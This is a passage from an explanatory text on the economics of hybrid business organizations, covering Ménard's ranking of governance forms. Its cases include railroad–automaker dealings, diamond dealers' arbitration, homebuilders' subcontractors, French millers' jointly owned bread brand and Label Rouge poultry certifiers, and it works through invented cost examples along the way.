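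In a hypothetical example of a change two managers might have to handle, the automaker decides in March to redesign its door, and the new panels will not fit the railroad's racks.

1. The automaker's manager telephones his counterpart at the railroad before the company announces the redesign.
2. They compare figures and agree that refitting the racks will cost about $300,000.
3. The railroad pays for the refit at once, so that deliveries continue. In return, the automaker's manager promises to send the railroad the freight of a second plant, which should earn it about $100,000 a year.
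4. Each manager persuades his own company to accept the deal.
5. If the second plant ships less than they expected, the railroad's manager raises the matter, and the automaker makes up the difference in some other way.

No court would enforce the promise about the second plant. The railroad needs three years to recover its money, and until then it depends on the automaker's word. The automaker has reasons to keep its promise. It needs the refitted cars, it would have to teach another railroad its requirements if it switched, and it will want this railroad's help with the next redesign. Its manager also has a personal stake, because nobody at the railroad will accept his word again if his company breaks the promise.

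The arrangement has weaknesses of its own. If the railroad's manager retires in the second year, his successor knows the promise only from a note in a file and has no history with the other company. The two managers must also agree on everything, because no one else can decide for them if, for example, neither will give way on the cost of the racks.

### After the law changed

The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 allowed railroads and shippers to sign contracts. The Federal Railroad Administration (1992) described the growth in confidential contracts through the 1980s as exponential. Macher, Mayo and Sappington (2025), in *The evolution of contracting*, examined millions of shipments from 1984 to 2014 and found that contract use increased over time, varied significantly between commodities, and depended on factors including asset specificity and transaction complexity.

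This growth complicates using the railroads as evidence for the ranking. If many parties turned to contracts as soon as they legally could, informal dealing had probably been the best option available to them rather than the one that best suited their needs. In the invented cost lines used earlier, the leader-led network was cheapest at an asset specificity of 1.75. If partners cannot formally hand over decisions to a leader or a governing body, trust becomes the cheapest form there, at 11 against about 11.4 for a merger, and remains so up to a specificity of about 1.86 instead of 1.5.

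Palay's comparison is still informative because the parties governed standardized and idiosyncratic freight differently, even though the same law applied to both. More specific investments went with closer relationships. The comparison cannot show whether the parties would have wanted a stronger central authority.

The spread of contracts also doesn't mean that the managers became unnecessary. A contract can fix rates and minimum volumes for five years, but somebody still has to deal with the redesigned door. Ménard quotes the economist James Malcomson, who observes that in economists' models, informal agreements replace court enforcement but not careful planning.

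Contracts also have to suit the way the parties use information. Partners in a hybrid need to know how the other side behaves, but they may not want outsiders to know what they have agreed. In 1986, Congress required parties to disclose much more about their grain contracts. The number of these contracts then began to decline, although the Federal Railroad Administration found that about as much grain moved under contract as before, so the average contract became larger. The number may have fallen partly because some parties did not want competitors to see their terms.

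### Why a diamond dealer pays

Railroads and automakers are large companies with few alternatives to one another, but diamond dealers are numerous, and a stone that one dealer rejects can go to another. The risk in their trade is that a dealer may hold another's valuable stones before paying for them. The standard study is legal scholar Lisa Bernstein's *Opting out of the Legal System* (1992). The New York dealers she studied make deals orally, depend on their reputations, and take disputes to arbitrators inside the dealers' club. The club can punish members, and its heaviest penalty is exclusion.

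A calculation with invented figures shows why a spoken promise may be enough. A dealer takes stones worth $200,000 on credit. He trades regularly with 20 other dealers, including the seller, and earns $4,000 a year from each. He values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a dollar the year after at 81 cents, and so on. His future trade with one dealer is therefore worth

4,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 4,000 × 9 = $36,000.

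If he keeps the stones without paying and only the seller stops trading with him, he gains $200,000 and loses $36,000. If all 20 dealers stop, he loses $720,000. Cheating becomes unprofitable once six dealers stop, because their trade is worth $216,000 to him. The seller is therefore protected only if at least five other dealers hear what happened and also stop.

News alone may not produce this result. The buyer will say that the stones were of lower quality than the seller promised, and the other dealers, hearing both stories, may not know whom to believe. Some will also be tempted to keep trading with him because it is profitable. Arbitration helps with the first problem by replacing the two stories with one finding by people who know the trade. Exclusion helps with the second by withdrawing the buyer's access to the club, whether or not an individual dealer would have avoided him.

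A trade may also have reasons to prefer its own arbitrators to a judge. Williamson, in *Economics of governance*, quotes the legal scholar Marc Galanter, who wrote that the parties to a dispute can often devise better solutions than professionals who must apply general rules with limited knowledge of the case. A diamond dealer can examine a stone and decide whether it was described fairly, whereas a judge would have to choose between expert witnesses.

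Other groups also use exclusion in this way. In a review of research on contracts, Gil and Zanarone observe that ostracism by local communities has been an important form of protection. Ménard mentions Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, merchants in the medieval Mediterranean who enforced agreements through their social network. He also compares the private governments of hybrids to the merchant law under which traders once judged one another's disputes.

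### Calculation or something more

Williamson argued in a 1993 article that what people call trust between businesses is really calculation. On this view, a company extends credit because it expects the other side to gain more from paying than from cheating. Williamson thought calling this trust only confused matters, and he kept the word mainly for close personal relationships, such as those between family and friends. Ménard's account of trust is similar, but he notes that others, including the political scientist Margaret Levi, have challenged the calculative view.

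The diamond example supports Williamson as long as the dealer expects to stay in business. But if he plans to retire after one more year, his remaining trade is worth only 20 × 4,000 × 0.9 = $72,000, so exclusion would cost him much less than the $200,000 he could keep. If only this calculation mattered, dealers would refuse credit to anyone near retirement.

A defender of the calculative view can offer several plausible reasons for the dealer to pay. He may want to pass the business to his daughter, who would inherit his reputation, or he may hope to sell it. A state court may also enforce the arbitrators' award against his savings. But a determined economist can always think of another reason, and Williamson himself makes the same complaint about careless uses of transaction costs.

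The opposing view starts from the limits on human reasoning that Williamson himself stressed. A railroad manager who handles hundreds of small requests a year can hardly work out the lifetime value of honesty each time. He is more likely to follow a rule, such as never misquoting a cost to a partner, even when a lie would go unnoticed. Shared values can support such rules. Ménard cites the management scholar William Ouchi's work on "clans", groups whose social similarity helps keep members from taking advantage of one another.

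The two views can be partly combined. People may adopt honest habits because honesty usually benefits them, and then stay honest when it does not. Ménard thinks the values and social setting in which trust develops may help explain why partners with similar transactions choose different types of hybrid, and he refers to Williamson's own work on this point. A penalty that would frighten a dealer in a close community may have little effect where people move in and out of the trade.

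To tell the views apart, researchers would need to observe partners in situations where a calculating partner would cheat, such as the last deals of dealers who have no heirs in the trade and no assets a court could reach. If those dealers pay as reliably as others, calculation cannot explain all their conduct. If they default more often, or if sellers demand cash from them, Williamson's view gains support.

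The disagreement also matters in practice. If trust is only calculation, partners can strengthen it by watching each other more closely and raising penalties. If it depends partly on habit and mutual respect, constant checking may weaken it. An automaker that demands an audit of every refit may learn exactly what the racks cost, but its manager may stop getting the early telephone calls. The example of the retiring dealer suggests that partners need some protection beyond habit when the sums are large. For the many small adjustments between railroads and shippers, checking could easily cost more than it saves.

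### Where the diamond trade belongs

In 2021 Ménard placed the "tight network" of diamond dealers among the loosest hybrids, alongside the biotechnology firms around Boston that exchange knowledge across open boundaries. He had reason to, since the dealers coordinate mainly through information about one another and keep their own stones and profits, and no one tells them what to buy, whom to sell to or what price to ask.

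The tribunal makes the placement harder to accept, because a club that takes over its members' disputes and can exclude them looks a good deal like a governing body. Ménard treated an internal court as part of a strong private government when he studied a group of French millers who had created a shared brand of bread. But in his 2021 survey he lists private courts and ostracism among the less formal ways of controlling partners. A tribunal with procedures and penalties is informal only in the sense that the state does not run it.

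The difficulty arises because a central authority can be strong either by deciding many things for its members or by punishing them severely over a few. The office in the table is a hypothetical one that would manage the hinge die for a bed maker and its workshop.

| Arrangement | What it decides for the partners | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rail-freight managers | Nothing without both sides' consent | End of the relationship |
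| Diamond dealers' club | Disputes between members | Exclusion from the club |
| European food certifier | Whether a product meets the standard | Loss of the label |
| Office for the hinge die | When to recut the die | Fines |

The club's authority is close in scope to that of the rail managers, because the club becomes involved only when a deal goes wrong. But its penalty is stronger than the office's, whose members would survive a fine. Ménard's placement is defensible because the ranking concerns how far partners centralize their decisions. Still, a reader would be wrong to take the label "trust-based" to mean that nobody has power over the dealers.

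A more basic objection to the placement is that the diamond trade may not be a hybrid at all. Ménard counts companies that trade with one another repeatedly without pooling any resources as part of the market, not as hybrids. Two dealers who trade with each other for years do not pool their stones, but club members do share the club itself, including its arbitrators and the reputation that membership confers. If that counts as a pooled resource, the trade is a hybrid, although an unusual one, because the dealers all depend on the club but not much on one another.

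That pattern of dependence also explains why a trade with so little joint planning can have a tribunal. A railroad's racks tie it to one automaker, so the two companies need people who can adapt their shared investment. A diamond dealer instead depends on the whole trade knowing that he pays, and the club can take away that reputation without controlling how he runs his business.

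## Coordination by a leading firm and by a governing body: homebuilders and millers

A homebuilder decides which day the plumber comes, and the plumber obeys because he wants to work on the next house too. The diamond dealers' club has no such power over its members' daily business. The builder has his authority because every trade on the site works through him, not because the tradesmen voted for it. A group of French millers, by contrast, set up an authority over themselves and gave three of their members the power to expel any of the others. In both cases someone has authority over separately owned firms, but the plumber can do little to limit it except leave, while the millers can also vote.

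### The homebuilder and his regular subcontractors

Eccles (1981), in *The quasifirm in the construction industry*, examined how 38 American homebuilders dealt with their subcontractors, the independent firms that do specialized work such as plumbing or roofing. According to Ménard, the builders chose over 80 percent of subcontractors by negotiation. They chose the rest through formal bidding to keep up some market pressure, and even then they almost always invited the same firms. Each contract covered a single project, but in almost all cases the two sides had worked together for more than five years, and in one case for 37.

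An example with invented figures shows why a builder might mostly negotiate but sometimes ask for bids. Suppose he needs plumbing in five identical houses and compares his costs with the lowest price any plumber in the region would quote.

- If he opens every house to all bidders, he gets the lowest price, but he spends $300 per house comparing bids and loses $900 because newcomers don't know how he works. The five houses cost him an extra 5 × 1,200 = $6,000.
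- If he always negotiates with one plumber, who knows that nobody else will get a chance, the price may drift to $1,600 above the lowest. The extra cost is 5 × 1,600 = $8,000.
- If he negotiates for four houses and asks a few regulars to bid for the fifth, the occasional bidding may hold the markup to $600. If the regulars match the lowest price on the fifth house, the extra cost is 4 × 600 + 300 = $2,700.

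According to Ménard, Eccles also explained the arrangement as a way to share risk. Every building project is different, and demand for houses varies widely. A builder who employed his own plumbers would have to pay them through a slow winter, whereas an independent plumber can look for repair work. The plumber bears some of the risk of a bad season, and in return he has a good chance of work when building picks up.

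The builder sets the specifications and the schedule, and he can overrule a subcontractor who wants to come a week later. He cannot tell the subcontractor how to run his business or make him take the next job. Either side can leave when a project ends, though the subcontractor then loses his place among the regulars and the builder has to train a replacement. The builder needs no separate office to exercise this authority, only his own time and that of his site supervisors.

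Homebuilders rely on repeated dealings, as the railroad managers did, but they have more firms to coordinate. Ten trades on one site form 45 pairs of firms that could get in each other's way. If everyone goes through the builder, there are only ten relationships to manage. This gives him the kind of key position from which Ménard expects leadership to arise.

The evidence may overstate how long new relationships last, because a subcontractor who quarreled with a builder in their first year together would probably have dropped off the builder's list before a researcher asked about it. The long relationships are real, but a plumber starting with a new builder could not count on staying five years.

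### What limits a leader

Car makers and their suppliers have more at stake than a builder and a plumber, because they often invest heavily in equipment and knowledge that suit only each other. Jeffrey Dyer studied these relationships in 1996 and 1997, and Ménard cites his finding that longer relationships go with closer coordination. Ménard also cites a finding of Dyer's that seems to conflict with this one, that car makers repeatedly have their suppliers compete and use bidding to discipline them.

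A car maker can do both if it keeps more than one supplier. Ménard points out that a single partner is easier to monitor but increases dependence, while several are harder to manage but allow comparisons, which he calls a powerful tool against opportunism. Suppose the bed maker from the earlier example buys 50,000 hinges a year at $8 each and expects to need them for five years. Equipping a second workshop with its own $100,000 die adds 40 cents, or 5 percent, to the cost of each of the 250,000 hinges. If steel becomes more expensive and the first workshop asks for 60 cents more while the second asks for 20, the bed maker has good reason to question the first figure. The second die pays for itself only if such comparisons keep the average price at least 40 cents lower than it would otherwise be.

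Leaders have other ways to monitor their partners. Many write detailed specifications, often in annexes, which in Ménard's experience may contain the essence of an agreement. The French retailer Carrefour did this with the cattle farmers who supplied it. Specifications make it easier to see whether a partner has kept its commitments, and uniform ones make checking cheaper. Franchisors run some outlets themselves, which gives them a benchmark for judging their franchisees. A leader can also reward cooperation, for instance by offering better credit terms to distributors that meet its targets.

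These methods all need information from partners, which the leader's strength can make harder to get. A supplier that opens its accounts to justify a price increase also reveals how far the car maker could push its price down next year. Ménard warns that a dominant firm may capture part of the information its partners share and so threaten the continuity of the relationship. A leader that wants honest figures therefore has to use them with some restraint.

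The supplier also keeps its formal independence. A car maker can reject a part or give the next model's contract to a competitor, but it cannot replace the supplier's management or sell its factory. If the two have invested heavily in each other, the car maker would also lose by ending the relationship. To lead, the car maker must pay for engineers, purchasing staff and alternative suppliers, though it may recover some of this money by paying suppliers less. Ménard takes the direction of these effects from Dyer and gives no magnitudes, so his account of the studies does not show how far a car maker can push a supplier before the supplier leaves.

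### When the leader has too many partners

A leading firm's work grows with the number of its partners. In a case that Ménard takes from Loïc Sauvée, a maker of canned vegetables was an ordinary leading firm until it had thousands of farmers to monitor.

Suppose the company has contracts with 3,000 farmers and spends two hours a year renegotiating each one. This takes 6,000 hours, more than three people's full-time work. If the farmers form five organizations, and each spends 40 hours a year negotiating with the company, the company spends only 200 hours. The organizations also have to explain the results to their members, which takes another 1,500 hours at half an hour per farmer. The total falls from 6,000 hours to 1,700, and the farmers' side now does most of the work.

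The saving comes at a price for the company, because organized farmers bargain better than isolated ones. It also has to share decisions with the joint committee, on which the producers' organizations have four delegates and the company two. How much power the company gave up depends on the voting rule, which Ménard does not report:

- With a simple majority, four votes are enough, so the producers' delegates can overrule the company if they all agree. If one of them sides with the company, the committee is split three to three.
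- If a decision needs five votes, at least one company delegate and at least three producers' delegates must support it.
- If it needs all six, any delegate can block it.

The company could more easily accept a simple majority on harvest dates than on the price of peas. An individual farmer has less influence than a delegate but more than he had when he dealt with the company alone. He can stop growing for the brand, although he may lose part of what he has invested in meeting its standards. The company can leave too, by going back to individual contracts, but it would face the old monitoring costs again.

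The case lies between leadership and a governing body because only part of the authority has moved. To describe how authority is divided, Sauvée (2003), in *Allocation of decision rights within networks*, separates operational decisions, which keep costs down, from strategic ones, which determine what a network offers its customers, and asks whether individual firms or the network make each kind. In what he calls a quasifirm network, a strong central power makes all the main decisions, and the member firms are almost like workers except that they keep their own profits. In a strategic network, the center generally grows out of the members. A club network is at the other extreme, and its members delegate very little.

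The vegetable company seems to have started near the quasifirm and moved toward the strategic network. The committee handles many adjustments that the company once made alone, but the brand began as the company's, and nothing in Ménard's account suggests that the farmers now own it. Sauvée presents his three types as tentative and says they still need empirical tests.

### Thirty-five millers and one brand

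In the late 1970s the French were eating much less bread, and especially fewer baguettes. This made the millers who sold flour to bakers compete harder, and a group of them responded by developing a brand of high-quality bread. Emmanuel Raynaud wrote his 1997 doctoral thesis on the case, and Ménard, who supervised it, has written about it several times since, alone and with Raynaud. Their accounts are unusually detailed, but they are not independent evidence because they share a theory and largely the same material.

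Ménard reports that the millers drew up strict requirements for the flour and for the way bakers make and sell the bread. They signed contracts with thousands of bakers, who must use only these millers' high-quality flour and may never sell products that have been frozen. A joint entity owns the brand. Every miller has a seat on its board, which defines the requirements, develops new products such as breads that mix several cereals, markets the brand and controls quality. Outside this common business the millers remain rivals, and in the Paris area eight of them compete to supply well-located bakers.

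Because the millers share a brand, each is tempted to cut quality, a temptation that a leader with its own brand would not face. In an invented example, one miller saves 100,000 francs by delivering cheaper flour, and disappointed customers then cost the brand one million francs in profit. If the 35 millers share the loss equally, he bears only about 28,600 francs of it and gains about 71,400 francs overall. If all 35 do the same, each saves 100,000 francs but loses one million.

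To prevent this, the millers gave three members of the network the power to act as a private court. The three can investigate suspected cheating and punish it, and the heaviest penalty is exclusion from the network. If inspectors in the example catch one cheater in four, a fine would have to exceed about 285,700 francs (71,400 ÷ 0.25) to make cheating unprofitable. A miller may be unable or unwilling to pay that much. But if the brand earns him 60,000 francs a year, and he values the future as the diamond dealer did, exclusion costs him nine times that amount, or 540,000 francs. A one-in-four risk of that loss outweighs the 71,400-franc gain from cheating.

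Ménard and Raynaud (2009), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, compare the millers' agreement to be bound by a court with Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. When millers agree to a court before anyone has cheated, they do not yet know which of them it will punish, so each has reason to want a strict court to protect him from the other 34. A miller who has been caught would prefer a lenient court, but he can no longer choose one.

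The center that Ménard and Raynaud describe can discipline the millers and start its own initiatives. They report that the arrangement has had lasting success in a highly competitive market. But one successful case cannot show how many similar groups of millers failed, or whether this group would have done well with a weaker center.

### Voting among competitors

When 35 owners with different interests hand over authority, they need a way to reach decisions together, a problem that a leading firm can avoid. In *Equity-based Governance Structures*, Ménard and Raynaud found that both the number of people who decide and the majority they need vary with the type of decision. They interpret this as a way of saving on the costs of deciding together, and suggest that research on voting in political science could help explain such private organizations.

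In their interpretation, a small committee decides quickly but may overlook the interests of those outside it. If each miller present at a decision spends one unit of time on it, a committee of three spends 3 units and the full group 35.

| Decision | Who decides | Time | Expected harm from a poor choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to retest a flour sample | 3 millers | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Whether to retest a flour sample | 35 millers | 35 | 0.5 | 35.5 |
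| Whether to require a different wheat | 3 millers | 3 | 80 | 83 |
| Whether to require a different wheat | 35 millers | 35 | 10 | 45 |

In this example, the millers should leave the flour sample to the committee and decide about the wheat together. A single procedure for both would waste time on the sample or risk too much on the wheat.

The required majority also determines who can be overruled. If each of the 35 has one vote and a change needs two thirds, 24 votes are enough, and the 27 millers outside Paris can overrule the eight in the city. If a change needs four fifths, or 28 votes, the eight can block it by voting together. Requiring a larger majority protects minorities but also makes it easier for them to hold out for concessions.

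The millers' entity also has authority over more than the brand. Ménard and Raynaud found that the arrangement created and allocated decision rights over the partners' existing assets as well as the new ones. A miller who joins therefore hands over some control of his own business as well as of the shared project, whereas the other office would manage only the hinge die. An observer who looked only at the pooled property could underestimate the center's strength.

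A weakness of the court is that its judges, unlike a leading firm's managers, compete with the people they judge. If a Paris miller is accused, a judge from Paris might hope to win his bakers as customers. If the three judges were drawn by lot from the other 34 millers, seven of whom also operate in Paris, the chance that at least one came from Paris would be 1 − (27 × 26 × 25) ÷ (34 × 33 × 32), or about 51 percent. The group could exclude local rivals from a case, but the remaining judges might know less about the local market. But a judge who helps expel a competitor unfairly must expect that the next court may treat him the same way.

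### Bakers without a seat

The bakers, by contrast, run their shops as franchisees, and Ménard mentions no seat for them on the board. The millers delegated authority to the entity, but the bakers can only accept or decline that authority, much as they would with a single leading firm.

Uniform rules make it practical to deal with thousands of shops. Ménard notes that franchise contracts are usually standardized and do not allow for differences such as location. This saves the cost of writing and supervising many different contracts and leaves shops less room to argue for exceptions. As a result, a village baker may have to work under the same terms as one beside a busy Paris station.

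Grands Moulins de Paris' *Campaillette* presents a present-day network of 1,000 independent bakers that use the brand of a single milling company rather than a group of millers, and describes it as "neither a chain nor a franchise" but a collective. The company's promotional page is weak evidence about how much say the bakers have. Still, with one milling company behind the brand, there is no need to stop 35 millers from exploiting one another's reputation. The company can control its flour through ordinary management and needs rules mainly for the bakers.

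A miller has a vote but would still find it hard to leave. He would keep his mill but could lose his bakers, who have promised to use only flour from the brand's millers and would have to switch to another member or give up the brand. The table compares the partners' positions.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can be overruled | Who can leave | Cost of the center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homebuilder | Builder, on specifications and schedule | Subcontractor, during a project | Either side, after each project | Little beyond the builder's own time |
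| Car maker | Car maker, on the part and the next order | Supplier, on what the buyer will accept | Either side, at a high cost if investments are specific | Engineers, purchasing staff, second sources |
| Canned vegetables | Joint committee, on disputes and gaps in contracts | The company, if a simple majority is enough | Farmers and company, with some loss | Delegates, meetings, producers' organizations |
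| Millers' brand, for millers | Board and court, on quality, products and penalties | Any miller whom the required majority outvotes | Any miller, who then loses the brand | A permanent entity, quality control, court |
| Millers' brand, for bakers | The millers' entity | Any baker, on the brand's rules | Any baker, who then loses the brand | Inspections and uniform rules |

The millers' entity is the most expensive center in the table, and the millers have to pay for it even when no one cheats. Suppose it costs 3.5 million francs a year, or 100,000 per miller. In the earlier example, each case of cheating cost the group one million francs in lost profit and saved the cheater 100,000, a net loss of 900,000. The entity would have to prevent about four such cases a year to cover its cost through discipline alone. Its work on marketing and new products lowers that number. A group of five millers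 who all know one another might not need a court.

### Is the millers' entity a hybrid?

*Internal and external hybrids and the nature of joint ventures* offers an objection to classifying the millers' venture as a hybrid. The chapter recognizes only two basic methods of organization, hierarchy and the price system. Firms that add some price incentives to hierarchy are internal hybrids, and market transactions that include some constraints on behavior are external hybrids. The chapter treats joint ventures in which the partners hold shares as a particular type of firm, like cooperatives and partnerships, so they belong to neither group.

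On this view, the joint entity is simply a firm with 35 owners, and the contracts with the bakers are external hybrids, since the bakers sell bread at their own risk but accept rules about flour and freezing. The classification explains the bakers' side well. Ménard and Raynaud also give it some support, since they think the venture's decision-making procedures are relevant to every organization governed by its shareholders, including the traditional firm.

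It works less well for the mills themselves. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote on its business, but the company does not normally inspect their other businesses or penalize them for poor quality. The millers' entity has this authority over its owners, who still run separate and partly competing companies. The entity may well be a firm in its own right, but the hybrid is the larger arrangement that connects it to the 35 mills.

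## Does need predict form? French poultry labels and 1,570 alliances

The homebuilder and the millers fit the ranking well, but Ménard picked them to illustrate it. A stricter test would take many hybrids, or several with the same needs, and check whether the partners chose the form that discrete alignment predicts. A large sample of company alliances generally supports the ranking. French producers of quality chicken are harder to fit into it, because three groups did much the same work under three different forms for more than twenty years.

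### Control in 1,570 alliances

Companies form alliances for purposes such as developing a product together or transferring a technology. Some partners only sign a contract, while others set up a jointly owned company with its own board and managers, which gives them far more control over the work. In *The architecture of cooperation*, Gulati and Singh (1998) asked why companies choose different forms. They ranked the forms by how much hierarchical control each involved, and took their data from alliance announcements. According to Ménard, they looked at 1,570 alliances among American, Japanese and European firms between 1970 and 1989, in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and automobiles.

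They considered two reasons for wanting control. The first is the cost of coordination, which rises when the partners' tasks depend on each other and the joint work is complex. The second is what they call appropriation concerns, the worry that a partner will take value that isn't its own, for instance by copying know-how.

In a hypothetical alliance, one company has a new drug and another makes inhalers. If the drug is finished before work on the inhaler begins, the drug company can write down the dose and the inhaler company can design for it. If they develop both at the same time, every change in the dose may require a new valve, and somebody has to settle such questions every week. This coordination cost would exist even if the partners trusted each other completely. The inhaler company may also learn how to make the drug and use that knowledge for its own product, a danger that exists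 even when the work needs hardly any coordination.

Gulati and Singh found that expected coordination costs and appropriation concerns both influenced the amount of hierarchical control in alliances. Ménard cites their study, among others, for the view that partners centralize coordination more as appropriation concerns grow. The result on coordination costs is more interesting for the ranking because it supports the claim that honest partners may also want a stronger center, whereas transaction cost economists had mostly explained control by the fear of opportunism. Gulati and Wohlgezogen later treated cooperation and coordination as separate sides of an alliance in *The Two Facets of Collaboration*.

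The study comes close to testing the ranking, but tasks can depend on each other when assets do not. Two engineering firms may have to talk every day about a bridge while using computers and skills that would be just as valuable elsewhere. The workshop with the hinge die, by contrast, depends heavily on the bed maker but has little to discuss with it in a quiet year. The sample also leaves out companies that traded on the market or merged, so it can show which hybrid partners choose but not whether they choose one at all. The announcements record the form that partners wanted at the start. If companies tend to notice their dependence only later, as Madhok and Tallman found, some of these alliances probably changed form afterwards.

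A tendency across many alliances also leaves room for many exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 alliances need a lot of coordination and 100 need little. Of those that need a lot, 60 choose strong control and 40 weak. Of those that need little, 30 choose strong control and 70 weak. Need and form are clearly linked, and predicting form from need would be right for 130 of the 200 alliances, or 65 percent. But always predicting weak control would be right for 110, or 55 percent. Knowing the need helps, but not enough to be confident about any one alliance.

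Differences in law explain some of the exceptions. Ménard reports that Joanne Oxley tested Williamson's model on technology-transfer alliances and found that the way a country defines and enforces property rights significantly influenced whether partners bought shares or relied on contracts. Two pairs of companies with identical projects may therefore choose different forms if patents are harder to enforce where one pair works.

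The amount of interdependence may also be too crude a measure. Aggarwal, Siggelkow and Singh simulated companies that make decisions together under different forms of governance, and found that different patterns of interdependence created different needs for coordination and for exploration, the search for new solutions. Although a simulation can't show what real companies do, the finding is a reason to record who depends on whom as well as how much. Macher and colleagues' recent study of rail shipments used real data, but it compared having a contract with having none, so it did not test the steps between a weak center and a strong one.

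### What a French label chicken requires

In the early 1960s, a group of French farmers set out to produce chicken that shoppers could tell apart from factory-farmed birds, which had a very poor reputation. They sold it under *Label Rouge* ("red label"), a name owned by the state. *Competition regulation against quality policy* (Raynaud and Valceschini, 1997) lists the main rules of the time. Farmers had to choose a slow-growing breed, give the birds plenty of space, feed them at least 70 percent cereal with no added fat or animal meal, and raise them for at least 81 days. The package had to state the chicken's age, feed and origin and name the body responsible for the checks.

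The rules made label chicken much more expensive to produce, as figures for 1992–93 show:

| | Label chicken | Standard chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Age at slaughter (days) | 86.8 | 44.2 |
| Average weight (kg) | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Feed per kg of bird (kg) | 3.05 | 1.93 |
| Birds per square meter at the start | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| Batches per year | 3.38 | 5.96 |
| Weight slaughtered per square meter per year (kg) | 76.6 | 226 |

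A label bird ate about 6.6 kg of feed in its life, against about 3.6 kg for a standard bird, and label birds yielded only a third as much meat per square meter of barn, so the farmer needed the label's higher price. He also had to sell on time, because the label set a maximum age as well as a minimum. Its defenders argued that if farmers raised too many birds, the surplus would grow too old and sell as standard chicken, below cost. Economists call this temporal specificity, meaning that an asset keeps its full value only if the right buyer takes it at the right time. The label's reputation was a second specific asset, which the farmers shared and any one of them could damage by cutting quality.

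A national commission of officials, people from the trade, consumers and specialists decided who could use the label. Applicants needed a certifying organization that brought together the farmers, the slaughterhouses and everyone else involved in production. It had to submit a technical specification, a plan for checks at every stage, the package wording and a list of penalties. The Poultry Site's *Label Rouge* describes the specification as a very detailed business plan that could take several months to get approved. It also says that a separate national committee, COFRAC, accredited the certifiers.

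Besides deciding whether a bird met the standard, the poultry certifiers could, according to Raynaud and Valceschini, change the specification, refuse or expel a producer, and withdraw a slaughterhouse's right to sell under the label. They also planned production. Slaughterhouses told the certifier how many birds they wanted, and farmers then received production and delivery dates. Members paid for this through fixed fees and a commission on their sales to one another. More than half of the board came from outside the label system, for instance from consumer associations and distributors, so that shoppers would have some reason to trust the checks.

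This much authority led to legal trouble. In 1994, the French competition council ruled on a case involving 13 certifying bodies, five slaughterhouses and the national association of poultry labels. The complaints included limits on production, fixed prices and contract clauses that kept slaughterhouses under the same label from competing. The producers replied that they could not guarantee quality without such controls. The council agreed that the label had brought economic progress but not that this required controls on price and quantity. It reasoned that if the label identified a better chicken, buyers would pay more for it anyway.

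A representative of the economics ministry suggested that because farmers under one label had the same suppliers, prices and production plan, the council could treat them as a single firm that was not colluding with anyone. The council refused, because a European standard barred the same body from both certifying products and coordinating producers. The state later specified that the certifier should only check and certify, and that a separate producers' group should organize production.

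Ménard (2003), in *Économie néo-institutionnelle et politique de la concurrence*, objects that competition policy rests on a simple division between markets and integrated firms, so authorities tend to be suspicious of anything in between. If a hybrid meets a real need at lower cost, strict rules may push partners into a worse form. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the poultry case, because a price floor can protect quality by stopping slaughterhouses from undercutting each other, but it can also just make chicken more expensive.

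### Three groups under one label

In *On Clusters, Hybrids, and Other Strange Forms* (1996), Ménard found that producers of label chicken organized themselves in three ways: a loose network close to an ordinary market, a tightly coordinated cooperative system, and a quasi-integrated group that worked almost like a single company. In his 2004 review, he reported that the three had competed for over twenty years and had all kept their market shares while demand for high-quality products grew.

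He called this kind of coexistence a puzzle because the products are homogeneous, the technologies similar and the assets "very comparable". If the needs were the same, the ranking would predict the same form for all three groups. At least two of them should then have had higher costs than necessary and, over twenty years, lost customers or reorganized.

The same happens in franchising, where chains that run some of their own outlets have kept up the mixture for decades. Ménard cites Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade, who found that chains respond to differences in risk, incentives and monitoring costs mainly by changing how much they franchise, and much less by changing the terms of the contract. A researcher who compared only the contracts would miss most of the chains' response to need. A chain can use its own outlets as a benchmark, which helps explain the mix, but this explanation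 doesn't carry over to the three poultry groups because they were rivals.

The poultry groups may have been more alike than their descriptions suggest. Raynaud and Valceschini point out that every label group, whatever its form, had a certifying organization at its center, and that none of the three forms was completely integrated. So all of them handed decisions that put the label's reputation at stake to a central body, as the ranking predicts. They would have differed mainly in how they arranged the rest of their business.

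This solves part of the puzzle but makes the term "loose network" hard to accept. A group whose certifier sets delivery dates and can expel members does not belong beside the rail-freight managers. The groups take three different forms when classified by ownership and everyday dealings, but all three have a strong center when classified only by who controls the label. The airline alliances raised the same problem.

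### Why all three lasted

Ménard thinks history only partly explains the coexistence. It does so through path dependence, in which an early choice keeps shaping later ones because changing course is expensive. A cooperative, for example, has members, staff and voting rules, so it can't quickly become a loose network.

The invented cost lines from earlier can show when partners would keep a form that is not the cheapest. At an asset specificity of 1.75, a leader-led network costs 10.5 a year, a governing body 10.75 and a trust-based network 11. Suppose any change of form has a one-time cost of 3, and partners value the future as the diamond dealer did, so a yearly saving is worth nine times its amount. A trust-based network that moves to a leader saves 0.5 a year, worth 4.5, and should make the change. A governing body would save 0.25 a year, worth 2.25, and should stay as it is. Path dependence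 can therefore keep partners in a slightly more expensive form indefinitely, but in a much more expensive one only if change is very expensive.

If this is the main explanation, the ranking is a better guide for new hybrids than for old ones. Researchers could test the explanation in two ways. Recently founded groups should have forms that fit their needs better than those of older groups, and groups that have to reorganize for some other reason should move toward the form the ranking predicts. The separation of certifying from coordinating was one such occasion, because groups then had to make some change anyway.

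Another possibility is that the groups had different needs that nobody measured. Farmers can have similar barns and chickens without being equally dependent. One farmer may earn most of his income from wheat and could give up poultry next year, while his neighbor has borrowed heavily to build barns and has no other customer nearby. If farmers of the first kind joined the loose network and those of the second kind joined the quasi-integrated group, each group had the form that suited it.

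Uncertainty is even easier to miss. According to Ménard, researchers have measured it by the variability of demand, the accuracy of forecasts and the stability of market shares. These measures mostly describe a whole industry, so all three poultry groups would score about the same, even though one sold to two supermarket chains that could cancel at short notice and another sold to hundreds of butchers.

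Hidden differences could be used to defend the ranking only if someone measured the farmers' debts, other income and alternative buyers in all three groups and found that these predict which group has which form. Anyone using the ranking to design a hybrid should look beyond equipment and ask each partner what it would lose by leaving.

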